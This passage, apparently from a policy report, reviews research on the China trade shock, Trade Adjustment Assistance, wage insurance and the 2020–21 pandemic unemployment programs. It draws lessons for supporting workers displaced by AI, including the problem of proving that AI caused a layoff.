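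Education made a large difference to how zones fared. North Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, manufacturing provided 43 percent of the jobs in North Hickory and 17 percent in Raleigh, and Raleigh had more than twice the share of college graduates. In zones with few graduates, jobs outside manufacturing also disappeared, and residents did not move away. In zones with many graduates, the employment rate eventually recovered, but largely because people left.

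Autor and colleagues also applied their method to the Great Recession and the decline of coal, and the pattern after the China shock looks more like the one after coal's decline. Areas that the Great Recession hit hardest had made up more than two-thirds of their relative loss in employment by 2016, although part of the gap later reopened. Coal-mining areas still had depressed employment rates in 2006, 26 years after the industry began to shrink.

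### The share of lost wages that benefits replaced

In the 2013 paper's estimates, for each $1,000 rise in exposure, annual wages fell by $549 per adult aged 16 to 64, and government transfers rose by $58 per resident. To put the two figures on a common base, the table applies them to a town of 100,000 people, of whom 62,000 are of working age, about the national share in 2000. The table includes Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the federal program created for workers who lost jobs because of trade.

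| | Change in annual amount | Share of lost wages replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | −$34.1 million | |
| All government transfers | +$5.8 million | 17% |
| Medical benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | +$1.83 million | 5.4% |
| Social Security retirement | +$1.00 million | 2.9% |
| Social Security disability | +$0.84 million | 2.5% |
| Income assistance, including SNAP | +$0.72 million | 2.1% |
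| Education and training aid | +$0.37 million | 1.1% |
| UI | +$0.34 million | 1.0% |
| TAA | +$0.02 million | 0.1% |
| Other transfers | +$0.65 million | 1.9% |

UI and TAA together replaced about 1 percent of the lost wages. The cash programs in the table, counting SNAP as cash, replaced less than 9 percent. Total household income fell by $493 per working-age adult, only slightly less than wages did.

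These shares are approximate. Autor and colleagues also estimate transfers per worker, which implies that benefits replaced about 14 percent of lost wages instead of 17. The margin of error on total transfers allows anything from about 6 to 28 percent. The dollar estimates for UI, TAA and medical benefits are too imprecise to rule out no increase.

The 2021 paper's estimates similarly imply that transfers replaced about 18 percent of the income lost over the longer period. For each percentage-point rise per decade in Chinese imports' share of the relevant American markets, transfers per person rose by 4.03 percent and personal income fell by 2.66 percent. Transfers made up roughly 15 percent of Americans' personal income in those years, so the increase equaled about 0.6 percent of personal income. Because personal income includes transfers, other income must have fallen by an amount equal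 to about 3.3 percent of personal income.

The increase was $257 per resident, and Social Security and Medicare provided $201 of it, according to the paper's appendix. Autor and colleagues found no clear increase in Medicaid or income assistance by 2019.

None of these figures include taxes. If taxes fell by 18 cents for each dollar of lost wages, as they did for the $1,000-a-week worker in the first section, the drop in taxes cushioned the loss about as much as all the transfers combined.

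### Why disability and retirement benefits grew more than UI

The 2013 paper's estimate for UI is so small partly because the paper compares annual benefits in 1990, 2000 and 2007. If a worker lost a job in 2002 and collected 26 weeks of UI, those payments would not appear in the 2007 figure, although they may have covered the rent for half a year. The 1 percent estimate is therefore a poor measure of how well UI worked in the first months after a layoff, but it does show that UI offset almost none of the lasting loss.

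Disability and retirement benefits have no such time limit. Most people who go on Social Security Disability Insurance keep it until they reach retirement age or die. For a given rise in exposure, disability payments grew by more than 30 times as many dollars as TAA payments. Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), a summary of the later paper, describes TAA's effect on income per person in exposed areas as "vanishingly small."

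Congress designed these programs for people who are too ill or too old to work, and they serve displaced workers badly on most of the five tests. A healthy 45-year-old machinist qualifies for neither disability nor retirement benefits. Disability payments generally start only after a five-month wait, and Medicare comes two years after that. People can claim retirement benefits from age 62, but claiming early permanently reduces their monthly payment. The programs do well on duration and financing, because the payments last for years and states don't have to fund Social Security or Medicare in a slump.

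Disability benefits also discourage people from going back to work. A disabled worker who earns more than a modest amount can lose the benefit, so a person whose health is borderline takes a risk by trying a new job. Autor and colleagues suggest this may help explain why employment rates stayed low. But the direction of cause is unclear, since many of these people might not have found work anyway.

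More surprisingly, aid for poor households barely responded in the later study. This may be because a spouse's wage kept many families above the income limits, as it does for the laid-off clerk's family under SNAP. People who stop working also lose the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax refund for low-wage workers, and that loss could offset increases in other aid.

### New jobs for different people

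Later research complicates the account of permanent decline. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) linked employer records to census data to follow individual workers as well as places. The table shows how a zone changed after 2000 relative to one with exposure one standard deviation lower, a fairly typical gap. The job figures are percentages of the working-age population in 2000.

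| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate, in percentage points | −1.4 | about −1 |

The more exposed zones eventually gained more jobs than they lost, but their employment rate stayed lower because population grew faster than jobs. The 2021 paper found no such population growth. The two papers control for different local characteristics, so the size of the rebound is less certain than the decline in manufacturing.

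Most of the new jobs went to people who hadn't worked in the factories. Many were US-born Hispanic workers who were children in 2000, or immigrants in their first American job. Women and college graduates gained the most. More than half of the job growth outside manufacturing was in health care and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants. These industries generally pay similar workers less than manufacturing does.

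People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 fared worse. In the more exposed zones, their employment rate was almost one percentage point lower by 2010, though it had mostly recovered by 2019. They were 2.5 points more likely to be working locally outside manufacturing and 1.6 points less likely to have a job in another zone. Autor and colleagues sort jobs into thirds by national pay level instead of reporting dollars lost. Workers who started in the bottom or middle third became less likely to reach the top third, including middle earners who stayed in manufacturing. Those who started in the top third had nearly caught up by 2019.

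Much of the fall in manufacturing employment came from factories hiring fewer young people, mainly white men without college degrees, as older workers left. A 19-year-old whom the local plant would have hired ten years earlier could not claim unemployment insurance, just as a graduate who can't find a first office job cannot.

The paper also suggests that Social Security and Medicare played a role in the rebound. Former factory workers stayed in the area and grew old, and their federal benefits may have paid younger people to provide local health care and other services. If so, the programs did a fairly good job of supporting local spending over two decades but did little for laid-off workers in the years before retirement. The authors offer this as an explanation to investigate. Their data track UI too poorly to show what it contributed.

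### Deaths after factory closures

The China shock also affected health. Justin Pierce and Peter Schott found in 2020 that counties more exposed to Chinese competition had higher death rates from suicide and related causes, including drug overdoses, especially among white men. But they also found fewer fatal heart attacks in those counties. In a 2019 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found more deaths from drug and alcohol abuse among young men in exposed areas.

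County death rates can't show whether the people who died had lost jobs. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter avoided this problem in a 2009 study of individual men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. The men's death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10 to 15 percent higher two decades later. Death rates tended to rise most among the men with the largest lasting earnings losses.

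Jonathan Cylus, Maria Glymour and Mauricio Avendano found in 2014 that when unemployment rose, suicides increased less in states with more generous UI, although the effect was small. Their study covered unemployment in general, so it doesn't show how many deaths longer or larger benefits would have prevented in factory towns.

### Was the country as a whole worse off?

Comparing zones shows how much worse one place did than another, but not the national total. If cheaper imports helped every zone equally, the comparison would not show that gain.

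Economists who model the whole economy generally find that Americans gained slightly on average. The average gain is about 0.2 percent in two of the models that Autor and colleagues discuss, one by Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro and the other by Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi. If the gain was that size, about a third of Americans lived in zones that lost overall. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimate much larger consumer savings from lower prices, and under their estimate the share falls to about 6 percent.

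Other critics think the estimates of local losses are too large. An essay from AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, argues that correcting problems in the original research tends to cut the estimated effects by more than half. One problem is that the 2013 paper combined the 1990s with the years after 2000, when Chinese competition was much stronger. The essay also objects that a later measure of exposure produced effects nearly three times as large, with little explanation of why that measure was better.

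The 2021 paper avoids the first problem by starting in 2000, but the second still applies because the paper uses the newer measure. A smaller shock wouldn't necessarily change the share of lost income that benefits replaced. The wage and transfer estimates use the same measure of exposure, so an error in it would tend to affect both alike.

The national gain also did little for displaced workers directly. A furniture worker who lost a $40,000 job could buy a cheaper television, but no program automatically gave that worker a share of what other people saved from lower prices.

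### How an AI shock would differ

Autor and colleagues presume that losing a job does as much lasting harm when the cause is technology as when it is trade. That is reasonable for an individual, but the two shocks may affect places differently. The zones that faced the most Chinese competition were mostly not the ones with the most routine work that computers could do. In a 2015 study, the same three economists found that Chinese imports reduced total local employment, whereas computerization changed which occupations were growing without reducing the total. However, computers spread over decades, so this finding is weak evidence that local employment would hold up under a rapid change.

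AI would probably cut jobs in particular occupations across the country. A laid-off insurance clerk in a large city could still apply to hospitals, schools and shops whose customers had mostly kept their jobs. Few cities would suffer the combination of closed factories, falling house prices and shrinking local government revenue that many manufacturing towns did. College towns and state capitals, which have large clerical staffs, are the most likely exceptions.

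One disadvantage of an occupation-wide shock is that moving doesn't help much. A furniture worker in Hickory could in principle move to a region where other factories were hiring, though few did. If employers everywhere needed fewer clerks, a displaced clerk would have to change occupation.

Manning and Aguirre's research suggests that savings would help exposed professionals more than clerical workers. Education could also help, since zones with more graduates adjusted better to the China shock. But other employers wanted educated workers then, and this advantage would shrink if AI reduced demand for them.

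Disability insurance might replace less income for displaced office workers than it did in factory towns. The rules consider age, education and past work as well as health, so an older laborer with a bad back and little schooling is more likely to qualify than an accountant with the same injury. Office workers in their sixties could still claim Social Security early, but those in their forties and fifties would mostly have to rely on UI, savings and their next job.

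Speed could make the largest difference. The China shock reduced manufacturing employment by an estimated 1.54 percent of working-age adults over more than a decade. The earlier example, in which AI eliminates the jobs of 2 percent of a state's labor force, is about the same size relative to the working-age population. If that happened within a year, UI would matter far more at first than it appears to in the China studies, because so many people would be claiming it at once. Many of those still out of work when their UI ran out would be too young for Social Security and too healthy for disability benefits.

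## Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress designed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for workers like the furniture makers of North Hickory, whose jobs had moved abroad for good. It offered up to two and a half years of weekly payments and free retraining, far more than regular UI. Yet in the towns most exposed to Chinese imports, it replaced only about 0.1 percent of lost wages. Members of Congress, academics and AI companies have all suggested TAA as a model for helping people displaced by AI, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026).

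### From petition to payment

A worker who lost a job to imports could not simply apply for TAA. First, a group of workers from the same firm had to send a two-page petition to the Labor Department, or have their union, employer or state do it for them. The department then investigated why the jobs had disappeared. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers and the TAA Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2021) sets out the rules in force until mid-2021, under which a group could qualify in any of four ways:

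- The firm's sales or production had fallen while competing imports rose.
- The firm had moved the work abroad or started buying it from a foreign supplier.
- The firm was a supplier to a company whose workers already qualified, or finished that company's products, and depended on its business.
- The US International Trade Commission had publicly identified the firm as injured by imports.

In most cases, trade had to have "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. The law defined this as a cause that is important but not necessarily more important than any other. A furniture factory that lost sales to both Chinese imports and a housing slump could qualify even if the slump was the larger cause.

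An approval covered everyone the firm laid off from up to a year before the petition until two years after the decision. Each worker then applied separately at a local job center. Weekly payments went only to workers who had worked for the firm in at least 26 of the 52 weeks before the layoff and were entitled to UI, so freelancers and recent hires did not qualify.

| Benefit | Amount | Main conditions |
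|---|---|---|
| Income support | Same weekly payment as UI, for up to 130 weeks including UI | UI used up; enrolled in approved training, with some waivers in the first year |
| Training | Full cost, with no federal limit per person | No suitable job available; reasonable chance of work afterward |
| Job search and relocation | 90% of costs, up to $1,250 for each | No suitable job within commuting distance |
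| Health coverage tax credit | 72.5% of premiums | Receiving TAA income support or wage insurance |
| Wage insurance | Half the gap between old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years | Aged 50 or over and back at work for lower pay |

TAA supported workers for much longer than UI alone but did not raise their weekly payments. At current UI rates, the $100,000 worker in Florida could collect up to $35,750 during a long training course, compared with $3,300 from UI alone. But that is still only $275 a week, which is hard to live on while studying full-time. For people who completed their training in fiscal 2019, it took an average of 459 days and cost $15,087 per person.

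TAA's income support had some features of an automatic stabilizer, because Congress didn't cap the total and every eligible worker had a right to it. But losing income didn't automatically trigger payments. Somebody had to file a petition, and an official had to agree that trade had caused the job losses. Congress also capped spending on training and related services at $450 million a year, which limited how much that part of the program could grow in a bad year. The whole program would expire unless Congress kept renewing it.

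### Sixty years of expansion and retreat

President Kennedy proposed TAA to build support for lower tariffs, arguing that workers hurt by them should not bear the full burden. The 1962 law promised up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, including UI. But workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss, and the tariff commission that judged the petitions interpreted this requirement strictly. It received 26 petitions in more than six years and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969.

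Congress loosened the test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. They approved 1.3 million workers from 1975 to 1981, roughly half of them in 1980. In 1981, Congress reduced the payments after President Reagan asked for cuts. According to the Cato Institute, Congress also required imports to be at least as important as any other cause of the layoffs. It later went back to the 1974 wording. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Applications fell too, perhaps because many workers thought the program had closed.

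A 2002 law added the health credit and wage insurance to TAA. In 2009 Congress lengthened the payments and opened the program to service workers for the first time. The Labor Department approved about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010, the most since 1980, but by then China had been in the World Trade Organization for more than eight years.

The 2015 renewal included a schedule for winding the program down. Service workers lost eligibility again in July 2021, and a year later the Department of Labor stopped approving petitions. The House passed two bills that would have renewed TAA, but neither became law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). People already receiving benefits could keep them.

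### How many displaced workers TAA reached

From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Leibenluft compares this with estimates that Chinese competition eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. At 130,000 a year, the program would have needed about 15 years to cover 2 million people.

The comparison is rough. The 2 million jobs disappeared over several years, some because factories stopped hiring, so there was no laid-off worker to help. Allowing for this would make TAA's coverage look better. But the 130,000 includes people who lost jobs to imports from every country, not just China, and many of them never received any help.

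*The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (D'Amico and Schochet, 2012) summarizes a large study that the Labor Department commissioned. It reports that about half of eligible workers received a significant benefit, such as weekly payments or training, and that about half of those recipients received training. At those rates, about 65,000 of 130,000 covered workers would get substantial help, and about 33,000 of those would get training.

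Some eligible workers found another job quickly and didn't need help. Others had trouble with the rules. The 2002 law gave workers 8 or 16 weeks to enroll in training, and some state officials thought this deadline rushed people into choosing a course while they were still coming to terms with losing a career. In fiscal 2021, when the rules were looser, 95 percent of participants received employment services and case management, 51 percent received training and 11 percent received wage insurance. Less than 1 percent received an allowance for a job search or a move.

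TAA was also slow. The sociologist Monica Prasad writes in the Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock* that even after 1974 the first check usually came months or years after the layoff. The 60-day limit on decisions couldn't prevent this, because the 60 days began only when somebody filed a petition. Unions filed many petitions, but employees without a union might not have known that the program existed, and their employer had little reason to tell them before they left.

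### Did TAA help the people it reached?

The evaluation that D'Amico and Schochet summarize matched TAA participants with similar UI claimants who weren't eligible for TAA, then followed both groups for four years. TAA participants earned much less in the first two years, mainly because many were in class instead of at work. By the fourth year, they earned $3,300 less than the comparison group when it included all UI claimants, and about the same when it included only those who had used up their benefits. Even with the extra weekly payments, participants' total income over the four years was lower.

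The evaluation estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, including the cost of the program. Critics took this as proof that the program had failed. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, David Muhlhausen (2013) of the Heritage Foundation called the benefits "overly generous" and argued that evaluations found no gain in earnings from the training.

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reached a much more favorable conclusion. Some Labor Department investigators approved far more petitions than others, even from the same industry, and petitions were assigned to investigators almost at random. Groups that lost similar jobs for similar reasons could therefore have different chances of approval. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers through employment records and compared those whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict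 ones.

Workers who got TAA gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't get it. Higher wages accounted for a third of the gain, and the rest came from working more. In places with high unemployment, TAA also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry. The effect on moving is notable because few workers left towns hit by the China shock, though TAA reached too few people to change that pattern.

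The $53,802 loss and the $50,000 gain are not directly comparable because the loss includes what taxpayers spent on the program, while the gain includes only workers' earnings. TAA cost about $25,000 a year for each person in training, usually for two years, so spending per trainee was roughly as large as the earnings gain. Even on the favorable evidence, TAA was a reasonable but not exceptional investment. Hyman estimates an annual return of between 0 and 9.1 percent, and considers this a lower bound because some people whose petitions succeeded never used the benefits.

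The studies' findings on earnings still differ, partly because of timing. A worker who spent two years in training had only two more years to benefit before the first evaluation ended. Many participants in that evaluation also lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, so they finished training during the Great Recession, whereas the comparison group had mostly looked for work before the recession began. D'Amico and Schochet acknowledge both problems.

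The comparison groups also differed. Matching can account for age, past wages and other recorded characteristics, but not for everything that made TAA participants' prospects worse than those of ordinary UI claimants. A worker whose whole industry is moving to China may have a harder time than someone with the same pay and education whose employer lost a contract. Hyman's method largely avoids this problem, so it gives the better estimate of TAA's effect on earnings. That estimate applies best to borderline petitions, though, because any investigator would decide a clear-cut case the same way.

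In Hyman's study, the annual earnings gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year, which Hyman attributes to the new skills becoming obsolete. That is discouraging for anyone planning to retrain workers for an economy with AI. The decline occurred only in states where training was short, which suggests that the benefits of longer courses last longer. But the evaluation for the Labor Department found no link between the length of training and later success. It found better results among people who started sooner and among the 37 percent of trainees who got a job in the field they had trained for.

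Research on other training programs supports choosing a job before choosing a course. In 2022, Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed programs that train people for industries with strong local demand and work closely with employers in those industries. These programs produced large and lasting earnings gains, whereas Dynan and colleagues report that government training in general has a mixed record. However, the successful programs screen applicants before admitting them, so their results might not apply to every displaced clerk. They also need employers who are hiring. As a share of GDP, US public spending on training and employment services is less than a fifth of the average for advanced economies, so a sudden increase in demand for training would probably lead to waiting lists, as it did for TAA courses after 2009.

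### Wage insurance at age 50

Training does little for a displaced worker who needs a paycheck now or is a few years from retirement. Wage insurance instead pays part of the difference between the worker's old wage and a lower wage in a new job, a loss that UI doesn't cover. If the $1,000-a-week worker from the first section had been 50 or older and had taken a new job at $750 a week, TAA's wage insurance would have paid $125 a week until it reached the $10,000 limit after 80 weeks.

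*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) uses the age limit to measure the effect, comparing people who lost jobs just before and just after turning 50. The data cover 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Both age groups could get training and longer UI, but only the older one could get wage insurance. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which could draw some people out of work and hide part of the benefit. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the difference at age 50 among workers whose TAA petitions had failed.

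Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. The effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more in total than workers just under 50, a gain of about a quarter, not counting the insurance payments. The gain came mainly from going back to work sooner, since eligible workers spent nearly four months less out of work over the four years.

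The study found no evidence that wage insurance lowered wages on re-employment or sped up wage growth afterward. Economists had worried that it would encourage people to accept bad jobs. The study also found that the program paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less UI. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

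These results are encouraging, but they come from a small program. If millions of people had wage insurance, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to others, and the savings to the government would shrink. This risk is greater in a slump, when there are fewer openings, although Hyman and colleagues found similar effects in areas of high and low unemployment. The study also provides little evidence about workers in their twenties or thirties, who have more to gain from investing in a new career.

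Minor eligibility rules can seriously weaken a wage insurance program. A Canadian trial covered 75 percent of lost wages, a higher share than TAA did, but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Many couldn't, and the trial had only modest effects. In Germany, workers had to apply before starting a new job, and few used the program even after researchers told them about it.

Wage insurance also does nothing for people who can't find work. If AI eliminated many office jobs at once, wage insurance would help a clerk who found lower-paid work at a hospital, but one who got no offers would still depend on UI.

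### Effects on voting and trade politics

TAA was meant both to help workers and to make freer trade politically acceptable. By the 1970s many union leaders dismissed it as "burial insurance," poor compensation for jobs they would rather have protected. But later research suggests that TAA softened the reaction to trade where workers received it.

Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, job losses from foreign competition reduced the incumbent party's vote more than other job losses did. The effect was larger in places where the Labor Department had rejected a higher share of TAA applications. Margalit checked whether the department had simply turned down more people in Democratic areas and found that it hadn't. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc used 25 years of data to show that counties with more successful TAA petitions later produced fewer requests for protection from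 imports, while rejected petitions had no such effect.

Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump, who campaigned against existing trade deals, won a smaller share of the vote in 2016 in counties with higher TAA approval rates. The effect was modest and appeared in both the Republican primary and the general election. These comparisons are between counties, so they can't show how any one displaced worker voted, and places with successful petitions may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions. Still, three studies that measured different outcomes had results in the same direction.

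The estimated loss of $53,802 per participant leaves out any contribution TAA made to passing trade agreements. Nobody has measured that contribution, but D'Amico and Schochet note that even a fairly modest one would make the program's benefits exceed its costs, because freer trade is worth so much to the economy as a whole.

### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Administrators of a version of TAA for AI would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused. Suppose an insurer lays off 300 of its 1,000 claims clerks in a year when it buys AI software, loses 10 percent of its customers and moves some work overseas. With 10 percent fewer claims, it might have cut about 100 clerks anyway. The other 200 layoffs are harder to attribute. If the software allowed a small overseas team to handle the claims, both changes caused the same layoffs, and there is no correct way to divide them between AI and offshoring.

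The legal test would then determine who gets help. If AI had to be the major cause of the job losses, as imports did under the 1962 law, the clerks could easily be denied. They would probably qualify if AI only had to "contribute importantly." The U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), a Democratic bill to revive TAA, would go further by deleting "importantly" and letting a single worker petition for the group. If Congress applied that standard to AI, workers at almost any employer that used AI in the affected department might qualify, which would make the investigation nearly pointless.

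Trade investigators had import statistics, but no government agency counts the tasks that AI has taken over, so an investigator would depend heavily on the employer's records and explanations. Some AI job losses would also happen at companies that don't use AI. A translation agency might close because its clients or a cheaper competitor had switched to AI. TAA's rules on suppliers and competing imports covered the equivalent cases in trade, but under an AI version, investigators would have to trace the technology through other companies' private decisions.

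Even with import data, investigators made inconsistent decisions. Whether similar workers got help depended partly on which investigator handled their case, and Hyman's study was possible only because of that variation. This was unfair to workers, and the problem would probably be worse for job losses caused by AI.

Asking employers to report the cause of layoffs is cheaper than investigating it. New York now requires companies that give notice of a mass layoff to tick a box if AI was responsible, according to Andrew Dunn, a Harvard law student writing on the labor law site OnLabor. But companies that now readily attribute their cuts to AI might stop doing so if ticking the box led to a tax or a public dispute with their staff.

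Another approach is to use a rough proxy instead of proving the cause of each layoff. The Century Foundation has proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and combine it with information about the particular job loss. Dunn suggests enrolling workers automatically when they receive a mass-layoff notice, so they would not have to wait for a petition as they do under TAA. Dynan and colleagues mention large earnings losses after re-employment as another possible sign of structural change.

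Each substitute misses some people. A list of occupations could be out of date within months if AI improved quickly, and a small firm that laid off two bookkeepers would not have to send a mass-layoff notice. Earnings losses are the most direct evidence of harm, but they appear only after a worker has found another job. They could therefore determine who gets wage insurance, but not who gets help during unemployment.

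Leibenluft argues that most help should go to all displaced workers, with only limited extra support for those whom AI affects in special ways. This would avoid the delays of proving why each worker lost their job. It would also avoid giving an accountant displaced by AI more generous support than a warehouse worker whose employer went bankrupt and who may have less money to fall back on.

In 1973, Richard Nixon proposed replacing TAA with better unemployment benefits for everyone, and in 2012, Barack Obama called for a universal training program. Neither plan succeeded. Prasad argues that this is because universal programs seem unaffordable in a recession and unnecessary in good times.

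## The emergency unemployment programs of 2020 and 2021

In March 2020, restaurants, hotels and shops across the country closed within days, and new unemployment claims rose from about 211,000 a week to 6.6 million (Evermore 2026, *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*). Regular unemployment insurance (UI) could not pay most self-employed people. It usually replaced at most half of a worker's wage, and in some states it stopped after 12 weeks. The CARES Act, which became law on March 27, created a temporary federal program to address each of these gaps.

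| Program | Gap in regular UI | What it added | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) | Coverage | Benefits for people outside regular UI, at first for up to 39 weeks | $130.9 billion |
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation (FPUC) | Adequacy | $600 a week until the end of July 2020, then $300 a week from late December 2020 | $443.1 billion |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation (PEUC) | Duration | Extra weeks after regular UI ran out, at first 13 | $90.5 billion |

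The totals come from *COVID-19* (2023), an audit for the Department of Labor's Office of Inspector General. All three programs ended nationally on September 6, 2021.

PUA departed furthest from earlier practice, because no previous emergency program had covered freelancers, independent contractors and people with little work history nationwide. Applicants had to state that they were out of work for one of 11 pandemic-related reasons, such as a closed business, a quarantine or a lack of childcare. In Florida, where the minimum PUA payment was $125 a week, an illustrator who had lost their clients could get at least $725 a week with the supplement.

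### A flat $600 for everyone

Lawmakers wanted to replace each worker's full wage, but Labor Department officials warned that many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a different top-up for every claim. Congress therefore gave everyone the same $600 a week, which was the gap between what the average UI recipient had earned (about $970 a week) and would get in regular benefits (about $370).

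A payment that fills the gap for the average worker is too large for some people and too small for others. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, give the example of a worker who earned $600 a week and gets $300 in regular UI. The replacement rate is:

without the supplement: $300 ÷ $600 = 50 percent

with the supplement: ($300 + $600) ÷ $600 = 150 percent

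The table compares this worker with a better-paid one and with the $100,000 worker in Florida.

| Weekly wage | Regular UI | Replacement rate | With $300 added | With $600 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $300 | 50% | 100% | 150% |
| $1,200 | $600 | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| $1,923, in Florida | $275 | 14% | 30% | 46% |

Most unemployed workers received more from UI and the $600 weekly supplement combined than they had earned in their jobs. The supplement was very generous to low-wage workers such as dishwashers, but many professionals in low-benefit states still received less than half their old pay. Someone who collected the supplement for all 17 weeks got $10,200 from it, over three times the most that Florida now pays in regular benefits for an entire claim.

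Two later programs support the claim that states couldn't have handled anything more complicated. In August 2020, President Trump created Lost Wages Assistance, a short-lived replacement for the $600 that depended on a state contribution and excluded people with very low benefits. Evermore writes that fewer than half the states had it running when the money ran out on September 5. Congress then created an extra $100 a week for people who had both a regular job and at least $5,000 of self-employment income, which required states to check each claimant's earnings from two sources. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), some of the participating states still hadn't started paying it in February 2022, five months after the program ended.

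### What existing law paid

Regular UI paid $165.4 billion during the 17 months of the emergency programs, about a fifth of the roughly $846 billion total. Congress had to vote for nearly all the rest. Georgia paid about $14.6 billion in benefits in fiscal 2021, compared with $302 million in fiscal 2019. The state audit *GDOL's unemployment insurance pandemic response* attributes about $12 billion of the 2021 total to federal programs.

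Even the fifth that came from regular benefits was not entirely automatic. Congress let states suspend the rule that claimants must look for work. That rule would have disqualified many people when hardly anyone was hiring. But the emergency programs relied on existing state offices, wage records and payment systems, without which the federal government could not have quickly found most of the people it wanted to pay.

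The months after July 2020 give some idea of how regular benefits work without a supplement. Ganong and colleagues used bank records to follow people who stayed on UI from April 2020 to February 2021. When the $600 supplement ended, their incomes fell below those of similar people with jobs, and their spending dropped immediately. Spending rose briefly in September, when the replacement money arrived, then stayed low until the $300 supplement began. Regular UI continued throughout and prevented a total loss of income, but it didn't keep spending at its earlier level.

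### Crashes, queues and late payments

Labor Department officials told the inspector general's auditors that setting up a new benefit program normally takes 30 to 48 months. The first $600 supplements reached workers in mid-April 2020, about three weeks after the CARES Act passed. By August 15, states had received more than 57 million initial claims. Some people filed more than once and some claims were false, so the total measures the states' workload, not how many people lost jobs.

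GAO compared the number of claims in six states from March to May 2020 with the same months of 2019.

| State | Regular claims, 2019 | Regular and PUA claims, 2020 | 2020 as a multiple of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 73,151 | 2,493,233 | 34 |
| Florida | 73,344 | 2,013,785 | 27 |
| Massachusetts | 60,438 | 1,507,864 | 25 |
| Minnesota | 39,072 | 781,396 | 20 |
| Arizona | 56,999 | 839,094 | 15 |
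| Wyoming | 3,721 | 44,299 | 12 |

PUA claims account for much of the difference between Michigan and Florida. Michigan received 937,391 of them by the end of May and Florida only 136,174, although Florida has about twice as many people. States started taking PUA claims at different times, and some of Michigan's may have been fraudulent, so the figures don't prove that Florida's freelancers missed out on benefits.

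Evermore recalls that nearly every state computer system crashed in April 2020. State unemployment offices were also short of experienced staff, because federal money for running UI depends partly on the number of claims. That funding had fallen by about 32 percent after inflation between fiscal 2010 and 2019, as unemployment declined. States hired quickly once claims surged, but new employees needed training before they could settle disputed claims. Before paying PUA benefits, states also had to establish that the applicant couldn't get regular UI.

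As a result, some people got money within two weeks and others waited for months. In Ohio, nearly half of first payments took more than 70 days, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Workers eventually received back pay for approved weeks, but it came too late to cover rent due while they waited.

The delays continued after the pandemic programs ended. In fiscal 2022, which began just afterward, states made only 61.2 percent of first payments on time, and the next year they made 69.1 percent on time, according to the Labor Department's *Building Resilience* (2025). The standard is 87 percent. A surge in claims can therefore delay payments to people who lose their jobs long after the surge has ended.

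### Spending and poverty

The uneven delays gave Ganong and colleagues a way to measure how much of their benefits people spent. Their records covered customers of JPMorgan Chase and about 1.5 million periods of unemployment in 2020. They compared people who all stopped getting paychecks at the end of March, some of whom received benefits in April and others not until June. Both groups had lost their jobs at the same time and had spent similar amounts beforehand, so a difference in their spending in May was probably due to the benefits:

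share spent = difference in the two groups' change in spending ÷ difference in their change in benefits

The study found that people spent 42 cents of each dollar of benefits within a month. For example, if the first group's benefits rose by $3,000 more than the second group's between March and May, its spending would rise by $1,260 more.

This estimate covers regular UI and the supplement together during the most chaotic part of the pandemic. To estimate the effect of later changes in the supplement alone, Ganong and colleagues compared the spending of unemployed people with that of similar people who had jobs. Recipients cut spending by 31 cents for each dollar they lost when the $600 supplement ended, and raised it by 28 cents for each dollar they gained when the $300 supplement began. Their measure of spending leaves out most cars and other large purchases, so total spending may have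 changed by more.

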